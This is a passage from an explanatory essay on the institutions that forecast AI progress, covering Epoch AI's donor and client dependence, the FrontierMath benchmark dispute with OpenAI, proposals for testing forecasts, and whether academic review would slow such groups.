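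According to INET Oxford, the programme covers the energy transition and AI. The researchers will study how quickly people adopt AI and how its performance improves. One of their main questions is which technologies might develop so fast that they endanger humanity, a concern more common among AI groups than in research on experience curves. They also plan a public resource that Our World in Data will host.

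The school supports the programme with help from Our World in Data, but its announcement gives no budget. The University of Oxford's job advertisement *Post Doctoral Research Associate in the Economics of Technological Change* (2025) describes a two-year post paying about £40,000. The researcher would lead a small team of research assistants, help build a global database of technological progress and contribute to peer-reviewed papers.

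The programme has produced little on AI so far. Farmer presented its questions in an April 2026 talk, *Which technologies will shape our future?* (Oxford Martin School, 2026). The programme's page lists one recent publication, an August 2026 working paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues on how technologies spread. Its main forecasts are for solar and wind power.

The planned database could bring the two communities closer. Our World in Data already republishes Epoch's records of AI models, so the Oxford researchers may well use them too. Doing so would give the researchers a practical reason to check Epoch's estimates and to compare AI with other technologies.

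### Dependence on donors and clients

Academics may hesitate to rely on a group that has one main donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of about $50.1 million between June 2022 and October 2026. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of that, or about 96%, nearly half of it in a single grant in October 2026. The total leaves out small donations, income from paid work, and a grant from Schmidt Sciences whose size Epoch doesn't give.

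Coefficient Giving has also funded several of the other groups, so they are less independent of one another than they may look. If the donor changed its priorities, several sources of AI forecasts could shrink at once. The shared funding doesn't show the donor has influenced anyone's results.

Epoch's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it evaluates. It invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, explaining that any gains would give it more resources when its work matters most. Epoch therefore has a financial interest in the growth it forecasts. When choosing partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes, and it promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

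University researchers also take outside money. Farmer's professorship, for example, is named after the investment firm Baillie Gifford. But a professor's salary usually doesn't depend on one donor renewing a grant every year or two.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI over the FrontierMath benchmark became public in December 2024. The following month, Epoch said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set, although OpenAI had already announced its o3 model's score.

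OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the material was only verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. There is no evidence here that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders had to trust a company with an obvious interest in a high score.

Epoch's explanations of the secrecy aren't fully consistent. In a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source. Epoch said in a fuller statement that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. In June 2025 Sevilla wrote that Epoch had told the contributors who explicitly asked about OpenAI. In all three accounts, Epoch accepts that it should have been more open.

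Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to name a benchmark's sponsors publicly. It also plans to own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores.

Not everyone who cites the scores repeats that warning. To show progress on FrontierMath, Bengio and colleagues report scores of about 25% for GPT-5 and 20% for o4-mini, both OpenAI models. They explain that the problems are unpublished so that models can't see them in advance, but the passage doesn't mention OpenAI's access to them.

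### Testing the forecasts and the models

Even a group with no conflicts of interest could not yet prove that its long-range forecasts are accurate, because nobody knows the outcomes. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

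Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments with questions that resolve within six to 24 months. They cite an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Tournaments can therefore show which forecasters learn from their mistakes, but they can't show who is right about distant milestones.

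They also want other teams to test influential models, starting with Cotra's biological anchors. One team could rebuild the model and vary its inputs to see which ones most affect the predicted date. Others could build rival models with different assumptions or look for conditions in which the forecast would fail. A shared list of each model's assumptions would help explain why forecasts differ.

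Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Epoch's work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind fits poorly with that principle. Yet the researchers also recommend that governments and philanthropists help Epoch and other organisations expand their testing of AI models. The other organisations include RAND, which employs the researchers, so they have an interest in the recommendation.

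Sarma and colleagues call for econometricians and historians of technology, who would fill a gap in the field's expertise. Computer scientists can measure what a model does on a test, but they have less training in predicting how companies and workers will use it. Sarma and colleagues mention a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows why researchers should measure productivity instead of just asking people about it. Historians can add evidence about how long a working invention takes to affect the economy. Electricity, for example, took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity.

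### Would academic standing cost too much?

The main argument against seeking academic standing is that it could make the groups slower and less useful. Epoch tells its staff to "act with urgency", and Sevilla says the group often changes focus as AI develops. He attributes its early work on data shortages and on models that use more computing power while answering to its choice of questions. A university project with a fixed plan might find it harder to change direction. A time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about 100-fold over the two years of the Oxford research post.

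Extensive review can also leave a forecast out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that by 2027 AI might complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks lasting several hours. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of just over three hours at that reliability. Sarma and colleagues accept that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the reforms they propose would come too late to help.

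Academics may also neglect work that decision-makers need. Updating a database every week is unlikely to help a university researcher's career as much as publishing a new theory. For example, the Performance Curve Database is a useful academic resource, but its public series end in 2013.

These are good reasons to publish some measurements without waiting for a journal, but weaker reasons to avoid academic scrutiny of the methods, which change less often than the results. Epoch worked with MIT and still released its paper early as a preprint. METR still posts new time horizons as models appear, although its method has been through peer review.
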